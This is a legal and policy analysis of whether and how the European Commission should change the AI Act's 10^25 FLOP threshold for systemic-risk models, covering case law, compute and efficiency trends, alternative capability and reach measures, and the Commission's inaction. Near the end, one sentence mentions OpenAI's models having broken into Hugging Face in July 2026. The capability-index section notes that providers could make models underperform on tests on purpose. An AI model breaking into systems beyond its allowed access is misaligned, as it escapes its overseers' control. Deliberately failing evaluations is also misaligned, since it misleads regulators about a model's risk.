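Parliament, the Council and each member state can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act within two months of its publication, without showing that it affects them. They can sue even if they had a chance to block the act and didn't use it. In the border case, the Council argued that Parliament had lost the right to sue by not using its veto. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument because political scrutiny before adoption can't replace review by judges. So if Parliament failed to find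 the 361 votes needed to block a new threshold, it could still go to court, but it would have to argue that the act was unlawful. Disagreeing with the number would not be enough.

Companies must meet more conditions to challenge a Commission rule. Before 2009, a company usually had to show that a general rule affected it individually, which few could do. Since the Lisbon Treaty, a company can challenge a Commission rule that directly affects its legal position and needs no further measures to take effect. That change let Dyson sue. A developer with a model trained on 5 × 10^24 FLOP could probably sue if the Commission cut the threshold to 10^24, because the duties would apply automatically.

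Hardly anyone outside government could challenge an increase in the threshold. A civil society group might think that a higher threshold made the public less safe, but its own legal rights and duties would stay the same. The challenge by Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed because the measure did not directly affect their legal position, even though they were public authorities responsible for air quality. If this reading is right, only governments and EU institutions can challenge an increase in court, although developers can also challenge a decrease.

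Courts can also review a delegated act later. A company appealing against a fine can argue that the act it was based on is invalid, and a national court can ask the Court of Justice to rule on the act's validity, as a Czech court did over a customs rule for steel pipes. A company that clearly could have challenged the act directly but missed the two-month deadline generally can't use either route.

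Chamon advises anyone who challenges a delegated act to challenge the enabling clause as well. The limits in Article 290 bind the legislature as much as the Commission. If a court finds that an act stayed within a badly drafted power, the challenger loses unless it has also argued that the power itself is invalid. The challengers in both the Czech case and the hardship case did not make that argument. A developer fighting a cut to 10^24 would have another reason to challenge Article 51(3), because a successful challenge would keep the threshold at 10^25 until Parliament and the Council passed a new law.

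Challenges by companies and member states would start in the General Court, while disputes between EU institutions go straight to the Court of Justice. Chamon examined three delegation cases in which the Court of Justice corrected the General Court's reasoning, so a General Court ruling on the threshold would not necessarily be final. Annulment would normally restore the old threshold, but the Court can also keep an annulled act in force until the institutions replace it, as it did with the border rules.

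### Why the limits on agencies don't apply to the AI Office

The AI Office would do most of the technical work on a new threshold, and EU law has restricted the delegation of decisions to other bodies since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958. In that case, the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private organisations to run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that it could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to review, and not wide discretion, because delegating discretion transfers responsibility to the body that exercises it.

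The Court has since relaxed this for EU agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency keep its emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The United Kingdom had argued that, under the treaty articles on delegated and implementing acts, only the Commission could adopt such general rules. The Court pointed to the agency's expertise and its close work with national authorities. Chamon doubts that the ruling protects the Commission's role well enough.

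Neither judgment applies to the AI Office, because the Commission does not delegate power when it uses its own staff. The Commission's ordinary decision-making rules apply instead. The Office has no separate legal personality, and Article 51(3) gives the power to the Commission. The Office can propose a threshold of 10^26 and write the supporting evidence, but the Commission would adopt the act, and any lawsuit would be against the Commission.

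*Meroni* could become relevant if the Commission let outsiders set the threshold. The Commission may take advice from the scientific panel, national experts or a contractor, as long as it makes the final choice. A delegated act that automatically tied the threshold to a figure published by a private research organisation would be riskier, because that organisation would decide which developers were covered. The Commission could avoid this problem by using the published figure as evidence and adopting a new act whenever it wanted to change the threshold.

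## Which way the threshold should move

An official drafting a delegated act under Article 51(3) would first have to decide whether the state of the art calls for a threshold above or below 10^25. The article's wording supports either choice. The thresholds must "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising the number, since developers have trained their best models with more compute nearly every year. But the article also names "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for a change. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so this suggests lowering the threshold.

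### Two readings of the same sentence

The direction depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the best models of the day, it should rise with the frontier (the frontier reading). If it is meant to mark a level of ability that the legislature thought risky in 2023, it should fall as models need less compute to reach that level (the fixed-capability reading).

Heim and Koessler defend the frontier reading in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They argue that if the legislature had meant the most advanced models on a particular date, it would have named the date to provide legal certainty.

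The article's other example of a technological development, "increased hardware efficiency", also supports the view that the threshold should follow the frontier. More efficient chips make each operation cheaper, so developers can afford larger training runs, but they don't change how many operations a given capability takes. That is a reason to change the threshold if it is meant to follow the frontier, but hardly a reason if it is meant to mark a fixed level of capability.

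Algorithmic improvements are harder to fit into the frontier reading, because an improvement that every developer adopts doesn't change how their models compare. Suppose the best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. A rival can then match that model with about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. But the leader can use the method too, and the Act compares the rival with the leader's newest model. So efficiency matters mostly where one developer has better methods than the others, or can copy a leading model with little compute.

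The best argument for the fixed-capability reading comes from the purpose of the rules. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model appears, but on the frontier reading its provider could drop out of the class. Society may have built defences by then, which Erben and colleagues count as a reason to raise a threshold, but defences may not improve as fast as models do. Erben and colleagues leave the choice between the two aims to policymakers.

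The Act's text supports the frontier reading because it ties systemic risk to a level of capability that rises as the best models improve, and the Commission can't amend that definition.

### Three years of change

The negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, three years ago. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, and the compute behind the best models grows by a factor of *g*, the two readings give these thresholds today:

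**Fixed capability: 10^25 ÷ r³**

**Frontier: 10^25 × g³**

Until recently, people usually put *r* at about 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates between roughly 3 and 4. One is from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper then looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an efficiency gain of about a factor of 3 a year.

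The usual figure for *g* was 4 to 5 times a year, as recommended in *Training compute of frontier AI models* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the most widely used database of training compute. With these older rates, the fixed-capability threshold would now be 3.7 × 10^23, and the frontier threshold would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27, at least 1,700 times as high.

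Newer estimates widen the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The dashboard gives no rate for efficiency. The closest substitute comes from Epoch researcher Anson Ho, whose best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess could easily change.

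Other estimates are both lower and higher. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a rate of only 1.6 times a year when the data and the size of the model stay the same. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the lowest compute of any model at each level of ability has fallen.

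| Reading | Yearly rate | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | 1.6 (Gundlach) | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Fixed capability | 3 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Fixed capability | 10 (Ho) | 10^22 |
| Fixed capability | 60 (MIRI) | 5 × 10^19 |
| Frontier | 4 (Epoch AI, low end) | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Frontier | 5 (Epoch AI) | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Frontier | 6 (Epoch AI, high end) | 2.2 × 10^27 |

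The frontier rows differ by a factor of about three, and the fixed-capability rows by a factor of about 50,000. Part of the spread comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's low figure leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress, while MIRI's high figure includes anything that helps a developer catch up. The data are also limited, because companies rarely publish their training compute and models max out benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow one test over many years.

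Training has certainly become more efficient. Ho cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard test of general knowledge. But he estimates that such comparisons imply efficiency gains of only 2 to 5 times a year. He is also uneasy about his own best guess of 10 times a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model less than six years older and not radically different in design.

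### Close to the 10^23 mark

On the fixed-capability reading, the threshold would fall towards, or even below, the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would now be less than four times that figure. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would now be 10^22, and every model that passed the compute part of the general-purpose test would also be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, a category meant for the most advanced models. A single chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second could reach that lower threshold in about 116 days.

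A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would narrowly cover the larger of the models described in *Thomson* (2026). These models were built by continual learning, which means training an existing model further on new material instead of starting again. The larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 chip-hours, which a thousand chips could do in under four days. Its developers note that this is far below 10^25, so the stricter duties don't apply. If they had assumed a flat 30% utilisation instead of using measured values, the estimate would have been about 2.1 × 10^23, which is below even the lower threshold.

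Erben and colleagues warn that any cut in the threshold would greatly increase the number of models in scope. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

### Following the frontier in practice

The table's frontier figures are also a problem, because they all exceed the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, which was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold at any of those levels would cover no known model, though companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. The trend may also have weakened, since Ho wrote in February that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

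The Commission could avoid the problem by keeping the ratio between the largest known training run and the threshold constant. In December 2023 the largest known run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Applying the same ratio to Grok 4 would put the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues also recommend 10^26, but for a different reason. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they would rather have the regulator concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it automatically to a level such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which today would be 5 × 10^25.

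Part of this reasoning would be hard to use in a delegated act, because Article 51(3) doesn't include a manageable workload among its grounds. It does include evidence that last year's models have fallen behind. The recommendation may also become outdated quickly, since Erben and colleagues say they would probably have advised something different a year earlier.

### How many models are above the line

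The latest count on Epoch AI's pages, from June 2025, lists 33 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Some accounts from spring 2026 put the number at 12, and others at more than 30. Epoch's list may explain both figures, because its 33 models come from 12 developers.

Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. Grok 4 has since joined them. Eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and the chips their developers own.

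These counts are uncertain. For about a third of the models on the list, Epoch estimated training compute from benchmark scores or similar evidence. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute is public, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, over the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch also counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, so a regulator that treated some of those versions as separate models would count more.

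Projections cover the period since mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch's data. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a one-in-twenty chance of more than 306. Working back from 2028 using its yearly growth factors gives a median of about 77 for the end of this year. For models above 10^26, its median forecast is 81 by the end of 2028, and Epoch projects about 30 by the start of 2027.

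Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would therefore reduce the AI Office's workload for only two or three years, after which the number of models above the threshold would return to today's level. It would also have excluded both models from Mistral, the only EU developer on Epoch's 2025 list, which puts them at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Compute as a first filter

Moving the threshold is worthwhile only if compute is a sensible thing to measure. Heim and Koessler make a deliberately limited case that it is. They call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. They think regulators should use it as an initial filter to choose which models to look at, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do.

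They argue that no other measure combines the advantages compute has for that job. A developer can estimate it before training starts, at almost no cost. An outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. A compute threshold is hard to evade because cutting compute normally produces a weaker model. Large runs are expensive, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it.

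Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods had become 27 times more efficient since 2023, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today would count as 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This would build the fixed-capability reading into the measure. But the regulator would need to know each developer's efficiency gain, and expert estimates of efficiency gains differ by orders of magnitude.

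Heim and Koessler find that the AI Act mostly uses compute properly, as a filter, since crossing the threshold triggers notification, testing and incident reporting. The duties to mitigate risks and secure the model go further, and they want codes of practice to scale those duties to test results. A provider can also try to rebut the classification. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the Commission will then consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. This gives some relief to the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but less to the provider of one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that has fallen just as far behind the most advanced models.

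Later evidence has weakened one part of their case. In mid-2024 they expected that training after the main run might improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, but not enough to skip several generations. That September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

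### What a compute count misses

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The Commission counts that compute, but an operation used this way can add more capability than one used for pre-training. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

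Epoch's 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is about right and GPT-5 used less, a threshold of 10^26 would have left out GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship, on the day of its release. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, so GPT-5 may prove to be an exception. Still, a threshold raised to keep pace with the largest training runs can miss the most capable model.

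Article 51 doesn't count inference, the compute a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds none that imposes duties based on inference. A model can solve harder problems, with no change in its training compute, if its user pays for it to think longer or to try many answers and keep the best.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two together as a weighted sum of logarithms:

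**Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

With equal weights, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 10^15 per answer would score the same as one trained with 10^26 that uses 10^14. The paper calls the measure imperfect. For a legal threshold it has a more basic flaw, since inference compute depends on what customers choose to pay for. A provider could state the maximum it offers, but a model that anyone can download has no such maximum.

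Distillation is another gap, because the Commission lets providers leave out the parent model's training when they count compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a developer could distil a parent trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP into a model that took 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and the same reduction may not hold for frontier models.

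*Beyond Training* cites a list by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. The list includes heavy use of inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models and expanding a trained model.

Meyers and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from such techniques. They doubt that compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute. They object partly on principle, because a law that counts training operations favours techniques that use fewer of them. A developer choosing between one large model and several small specialised ones now has a regulatory reason to prefer the small ones.

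The criticism is fair as far as risk goes, but compute can still work as a first filter. Missing some models is acceptable if the regulator has another way to find them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But the Commission has to notice such a model itself. This matters more as the number of capable models below the 10^25 threshold grows, and raising the threshold would increase that number.

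### A capability index

The Commission has paid for work on alternatives. A pool of 15 outside experts produced six studies between September 2024 and June 2025, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes measuring capabilities directly, since compute only approximates them.

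They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Their example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has academic questions with ten possible answers. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 has the hardest problems from a set of mathematics questions, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They rescale each column so that hard and easy tests are comparable.

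They then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so that combination works as a measure of general ability. An earlier study by Ruan and colleagues, on which the method rests, found that three such combinations explained 97% of the variation between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the first, which gives each test a weight. To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result, as a fraction of 1, by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The table does this for an invented model:

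| Benchmark | Weight | Invented model's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 50% | 1.64 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 70% | 1.82 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 50% | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The products add up to 6.39, so the model scores 1.14. An average model among the 30 or more in the example would score zero. The regulator turns the score into a test by picking a reference model it considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, but leave the real choice to the regulator.

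With a score of 1.14, the invented model counts as having high-impact capabilities. If it got 45% on GPQA-diamond, its score would be 0.97 and it would not. Scoring models this way still leaves borderline cases, as a compute threshold does.

Hobbhahn and colleagues report that the result changes little when they remove benchmarks or models from the table. They also offer a simpler version that rescales every benchmark from 0 to 1. In that version, the method gives the four tests almost equal weights, so a plain average would work nearly as well and would be easier to explain in court.

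To keep costs down, testing would stop early for weak models. A model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would then take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed would take the remaining tests, which could include expensive ones where the model works as an agent on software or machine-learning projects.

An index of this kind would catch a distilled model or a reasoning model that slipped under 10^25, because it ignores how the developer got there. It has its own weaknesses:

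- Benchmarks wear out. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop one when the three best models are within a percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected that HumanEval had reached that point by May 2025. They want the benchmarks, the reference model and the instructions updated every six months.
- A provider could make its model do badly on purpose. Low scores would hurt its reputation with customers, and if the regulator got better results by the same method, the regulator's would count. But a provider could still train one weakness into a model, or do a half-hearted job of testing it as an agent.
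- The provider can run the tests only once it has a finished model.

The choice of reference model depends on which of the two readings one adopts. Keeping GPT-4o as the reference would follow the fixed-capability reading. Benchmark saturation would then be less of a problem, since saturated benchmarks could still show whether a model had reached GPT-4o's level. Hobbhahn and colleagues instead want the threshold to rise so that it always separates the most advanced models from the rest. They call lowering it counter-intuitive, because models keep improving.

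On the frontier reading, someone has to decide how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced. On Epoch AI's index in mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. If the top score rises 14 points a year, a cutoff one year behind the leader would be 152, and a cutoff two years behind would be 138. The choice between them can't be settled statistically. The choice of tests also matters, because Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra when only software engineering was counted.

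### Model reach

Another of the six studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), focuses on reach rather than capability. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Some harms depend more on that number than on how advanced the model is. A slight political slant that would matter little in a model with a thousand users could affect public debate if 100 million people consulted the model. *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, from the digital-policy project CADE, highlights the conclusion that wide use alone can make an older, less capable model a potential source of harm to society.

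The study turns this into a staged trigger. It sets usage levels above which providers would have to report, and lists what they would report, such as access through apps and through the programming interfaces that other companies use. It also explains how to calibrate the point at which reach counts as systemic. Röttger and colleagues want broad coverage with little paperwork, and present reach as a complement to compute and capability tests.

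Users are hard to count. A provider can count the accounts on its own chatbot, but when another company builds a product on the model, only that company knows how many people use it. The definition also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it, such as job applicants whose CVs it sorts.

Under the current Act, the study's figures would be most useful to the Commission when it weighs a model's number of registered end-users in deciding whether to designate it.

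### Combining the measures

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. These measures complement each other because compute is known before training, test scores after training, and user numbers only after release.

Combining the compute threshold with a capability index would also make it matter less whether the threshold moves up or down. If the Commission only raised it to 10^26, a model like GPT-5 might no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the AI Office would have to designate it. If the Commission also added a capability index, the provider would have to notify the AI Office once the model's scores passed the index's threshold. The AI Office would learn of the model after training instead of before, some weeks or months later than it does now.

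## Whether the power to amend has made the law faster

Any of these changes, from a threshold of 10^26 to a capability index, would need a delegated act. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to adopt such acts so that the threshold could keep up with the technology without a new law each time. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission has not used it. Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council have amended other parts of the Act through the full legislative procedure, which took 250 days.

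### How long a delegated act takes

Article 97 sets the length of only one stage, the scrutiny period. Before that, the Commission has to collect evidence, write a draft, consult experts from the member states and get its own departments to agree. It usually also publishes the draft online for four weeks for public comment. Translators then put the text into the EU's 24 official languages.

The table gives a quick and a slow case for adopting a new threshold. The four weeks of feedback follow normal practice, the scrutiny period comes from the Act, and the other figures are rough estimates.

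| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence and drafting | 2 months | 6 months |
| National experts and public feedback | 1 month | 3 months |
| Revision, internal approval and translation | 1 month | 2 months |
| Scrutiny period | 3 months | 6 months |
| **Total** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

The quick case assumes that the AI Office already has most of its evidence, which is realistic because the outside experts advising the Commission finished their studies in June 2025. Parliament and the Council could also shorten the scrutiny period, but they are unlikely to do that for a disputed threshold.

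Several national representatives on the AI Board wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods, according to the minutes of its March 2025 meeting in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025).

Even seven months is long compared with the pace of AI development. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows about 2.6-fold in seven months and almost tenfold in 17. In the slow, 17-month case, a threshold based on the largest runs at the start of drafting would be behind by that factor when it took effect.

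### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act took 1,198 days from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Even a slow delegated act is quick by comparison. The difference is much smaller when a delegated act is compared with the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

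A delegated act takes five months in the quick case and 11 in the slow case, counting from a finished draft as for the Omnibus. The Omnibus took a little over eight months, so the full procedure can be as fast as a delegated act when the institutions are in a hurry.

EU lawmakers were in a hurry because the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August 2026. In its proposal, the European Commission justified a delay by citing late technical standards, late guidance and slow preparation by national authorities. Denmark, which held the Council presidency when the talks began, told the other governments in December that it was "of utmost importance to move as fast as possible", in a paper published by the Council of the EU (2025). The Omnibus entered into force six days before the August deadline.

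The deadline also discouraged governments from adding contentious subjects. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective, and Finland opposed anything that could complicate the talks, including new prohibitions. By 17 April, according to the negotiating mandate published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Council presidency was asking governments for flexibility on five subjects, but not on the compute threshold. The five were the new prohibitions, the definition of a safety component, the AI Office's powers over AI systems, the labelling of AI-generated content, and national test environments known as sandboxes.

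The Omnibus left Article 51 unchanged, because the official text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, goes straight from an amendment of Article 50 to one of Article 56. But the Omnibus changed more than dates. Spain had pressed for a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the final law includes one despite Finland's worries about delay. Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold too if they had wanted to enough.

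On the day the Omnibus was proposed, the technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that it missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, was disappointed because she considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus only bought time.

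The delegated power may have been one reason the threshold stayed out of the Omnibus. The Commission could change the figure by itself, so it did not need to include the change in a proposal, and neither Parliament nor the Council had to take a position. Without that power, France and Germany would have had to pursue their request for an update in the Omnibus talks. This is an inference, but it fits the Commission's reported wish to keep the two subjects apart.

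### Requests for an update since January 2025

France was early to ask the Commission to revise the threshold, criteria and indicators. It did so in a paper of 20 January 2025, seeking the changes before the duties on model providers began on 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The paper also called for a pause in new legislation, so a delegated act was the obvious way to make the changes. The timetable was barely possible, because the Commission would have had to adopt the act by the start of May to allow for three months of scrutiny.

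At the AI Board's March meeting, the AI Office listed the work it planned to deliver, including the guidelines on general-purpose models, the code of practice and the call for members of the scientific panel. The minutes contain no reference to a delegated act on the threshold. They also contain little about what governments wanted, because the Board records a member's position only if that member asks.

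Industry groups took up the subject in the following months. In *AI Act Simplification* (2025), the German digital association Bitkom asked the Commission to revise the systemic-risk thresholds on a regular schedule and, in the long term, to move towards a test based on capabilities.

By the end of July, an update seemed to be on its way. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way to rebut the classification. Article 52 already lets providers rebut it, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure. The Commission preferred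 to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, which became the Omnibus.

The September meeting appears not to have taken place, as the European Commission's list of AI Board meetings has none between 30 June and 24 October 2025. The Commission may have given the briefing in October or in a smaller group, but it has published no plan.

Two more reasons to act came in October. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in which Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. On 23 October, Germany sent Brussels its requests for the Omnibus. According to Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, it wanted the criteria for high-impact capabilities to go beyond computing power.

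Among those pressing for an update, France and CCIA wanted the Commission to change the existing figure, while Germany and Bitkom also wanted it to reconsider what the figure measures. The Commission could meet the first request by replacing one number, but the second would require it to choose, defend and keep up to date a new set of capability tests.

In February 2026, two accounts of an internal Commission document on its priorities for the year differed slightly on the main ones. Bertuzzi named procedural rules for general-purpose models, sandboxes and the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) adds a review of the compute threshold. In both accounts, the criteria for designating individual models were among the tasks that the Commission had made a lower priority.

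The accounts are compatible, since a review can end without any change. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

The Commission has announced nothing since then. Its page on the AI Board's meeting of 20 March describes discussions of industrial policy and of the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office published answers to common questions about general-purpose models, including how the compute threshold works. Uuk's account of the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November, includes a review of technological developments but no item on the threshold. The Commission may be working on a draft in private, but even if it published one this month, the new figure would be unlikely to apply before spring 2027.

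If the Commission had started drafting at the end of July 2025, a new threshold would have been ready by the end of February 2026 in the quick case, and by the end of this year even in the slow case. The procedure therefore explains little of the delay. The Commission was faster with its guidelines, which need no scrutiny period and came out before the duties began.

### Why the Commission has waited

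The Commission has not publicly explained the delay. Four explanations are plausible, and the documents support some better than others.

A shortage of staff is the best-documented explanation. About 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety this summer, and the Omnibus made the Office responsible for supervising many AI systems as well as models. The Commission estimated that this new work would require 53 more full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff, according to December 2025 slides published by the Council of the EU. The same officials also had to prepare for August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the procedural rules for enforcement were the first priority.

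No document directly links the shortage to the threshold. Waiting to change the threshold also takes staff time, since staff must read a notification, and possibly a rebuttal, for each new model above 10^25. Replacing the number would take little drafting by comparison. The Omnibus added a clause to Article 64 that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any money.

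Disputed evidence is a weaker explanation for the unchanged threshold, though the disputes are well documented. The threshold should rise on one reading of the Act and fall on the other, and Meyers and colleagues doubt that compute is much of a guide to risk at all. But the Commission has had a recommendation for a specific figure from its own outside experts since 2025, and Article 51(3) doesn't require it to wait for agreement. An unsettled debate would be a better reason to postpone a capability index than to leave the threshold unchanged.

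Bertuzzi's April article describes the threshold as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. Raising the threshold would only remove duties, so it would disrupt few plans. Lowering it is a more serious concern, because it could make a model subject to the systemic-risk rules after its developer had trained it. The fixed review schedule that Bitkom proposes would solve much of this problem, because companies would know when the threshold might change.

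The remaining explanation is political. The Commission reportedly preferred to keep the update out of the simplification package, which is direct evidence that politics affected the timing. The report gives no reason for this preference. One likely reason is that raising the threshold in a package meant to help European firms would have given legal challengers an argument, because helping those firms is not a permitted ground for changing it.

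Since July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, raising the threshold has probably become politically harder. It would free some providers from testing and incident reporting while the Commission is questioning others about safety failures. That may help explain why nothing has happened this autumn, but it does not explain the inaction of the year before.

Staff shortages and politics together account for the record better than the other two explanations. The Commission had deadlines for other urgent tasks but none for amending the threshold.

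### Whether anyone can force an update

If the Commission fails to do what the law requires, a member state, Parliament or the Council can formally call on it to act under Article 265 TFEU. If the Commission doesn't state its position within two months, whoever called on it has two more months to sue for failure to act.

Sweden used this procedure against the Commission over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first had to assess the effects of the different options.

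The General Court ruled for Sweden in December 2015, in case T-521/14. It found that the Commission had a clear, precise and unconditional duty to adopt the acts by the legal deadline. The regulation did not make adoption conditional on an impact assessment, and even a compulsory one would not have excused missing the deadline. France, now one of the governments pressing for a higher compute threshold, was among those that supported Sweden.

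Article 51(3) also uses the word "shall", but the duty is conditional and has no deadline. A government would have to prove that an update had become necessary before it could complain that the Commission was late. According to LexisNexis' summary, the Commission may decide when to adopt delegated acts if the basic law sets no deadline.

The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in its 1985 ruling on Parliament's suit against the Council over transport policy. It held that the Council had failed to act where the treaty required it to open up transport services within a set period. But it rejected the broader complaint that the Council had not created a common transport policy, because the treaty gave the Council too much discretion over the content and order of that policy.

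A government that wanted to use the Swedish case for the threshold would have some good evidence:

- The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold.
- Outside experts whom the Commission paid for advice recommended 10^26.
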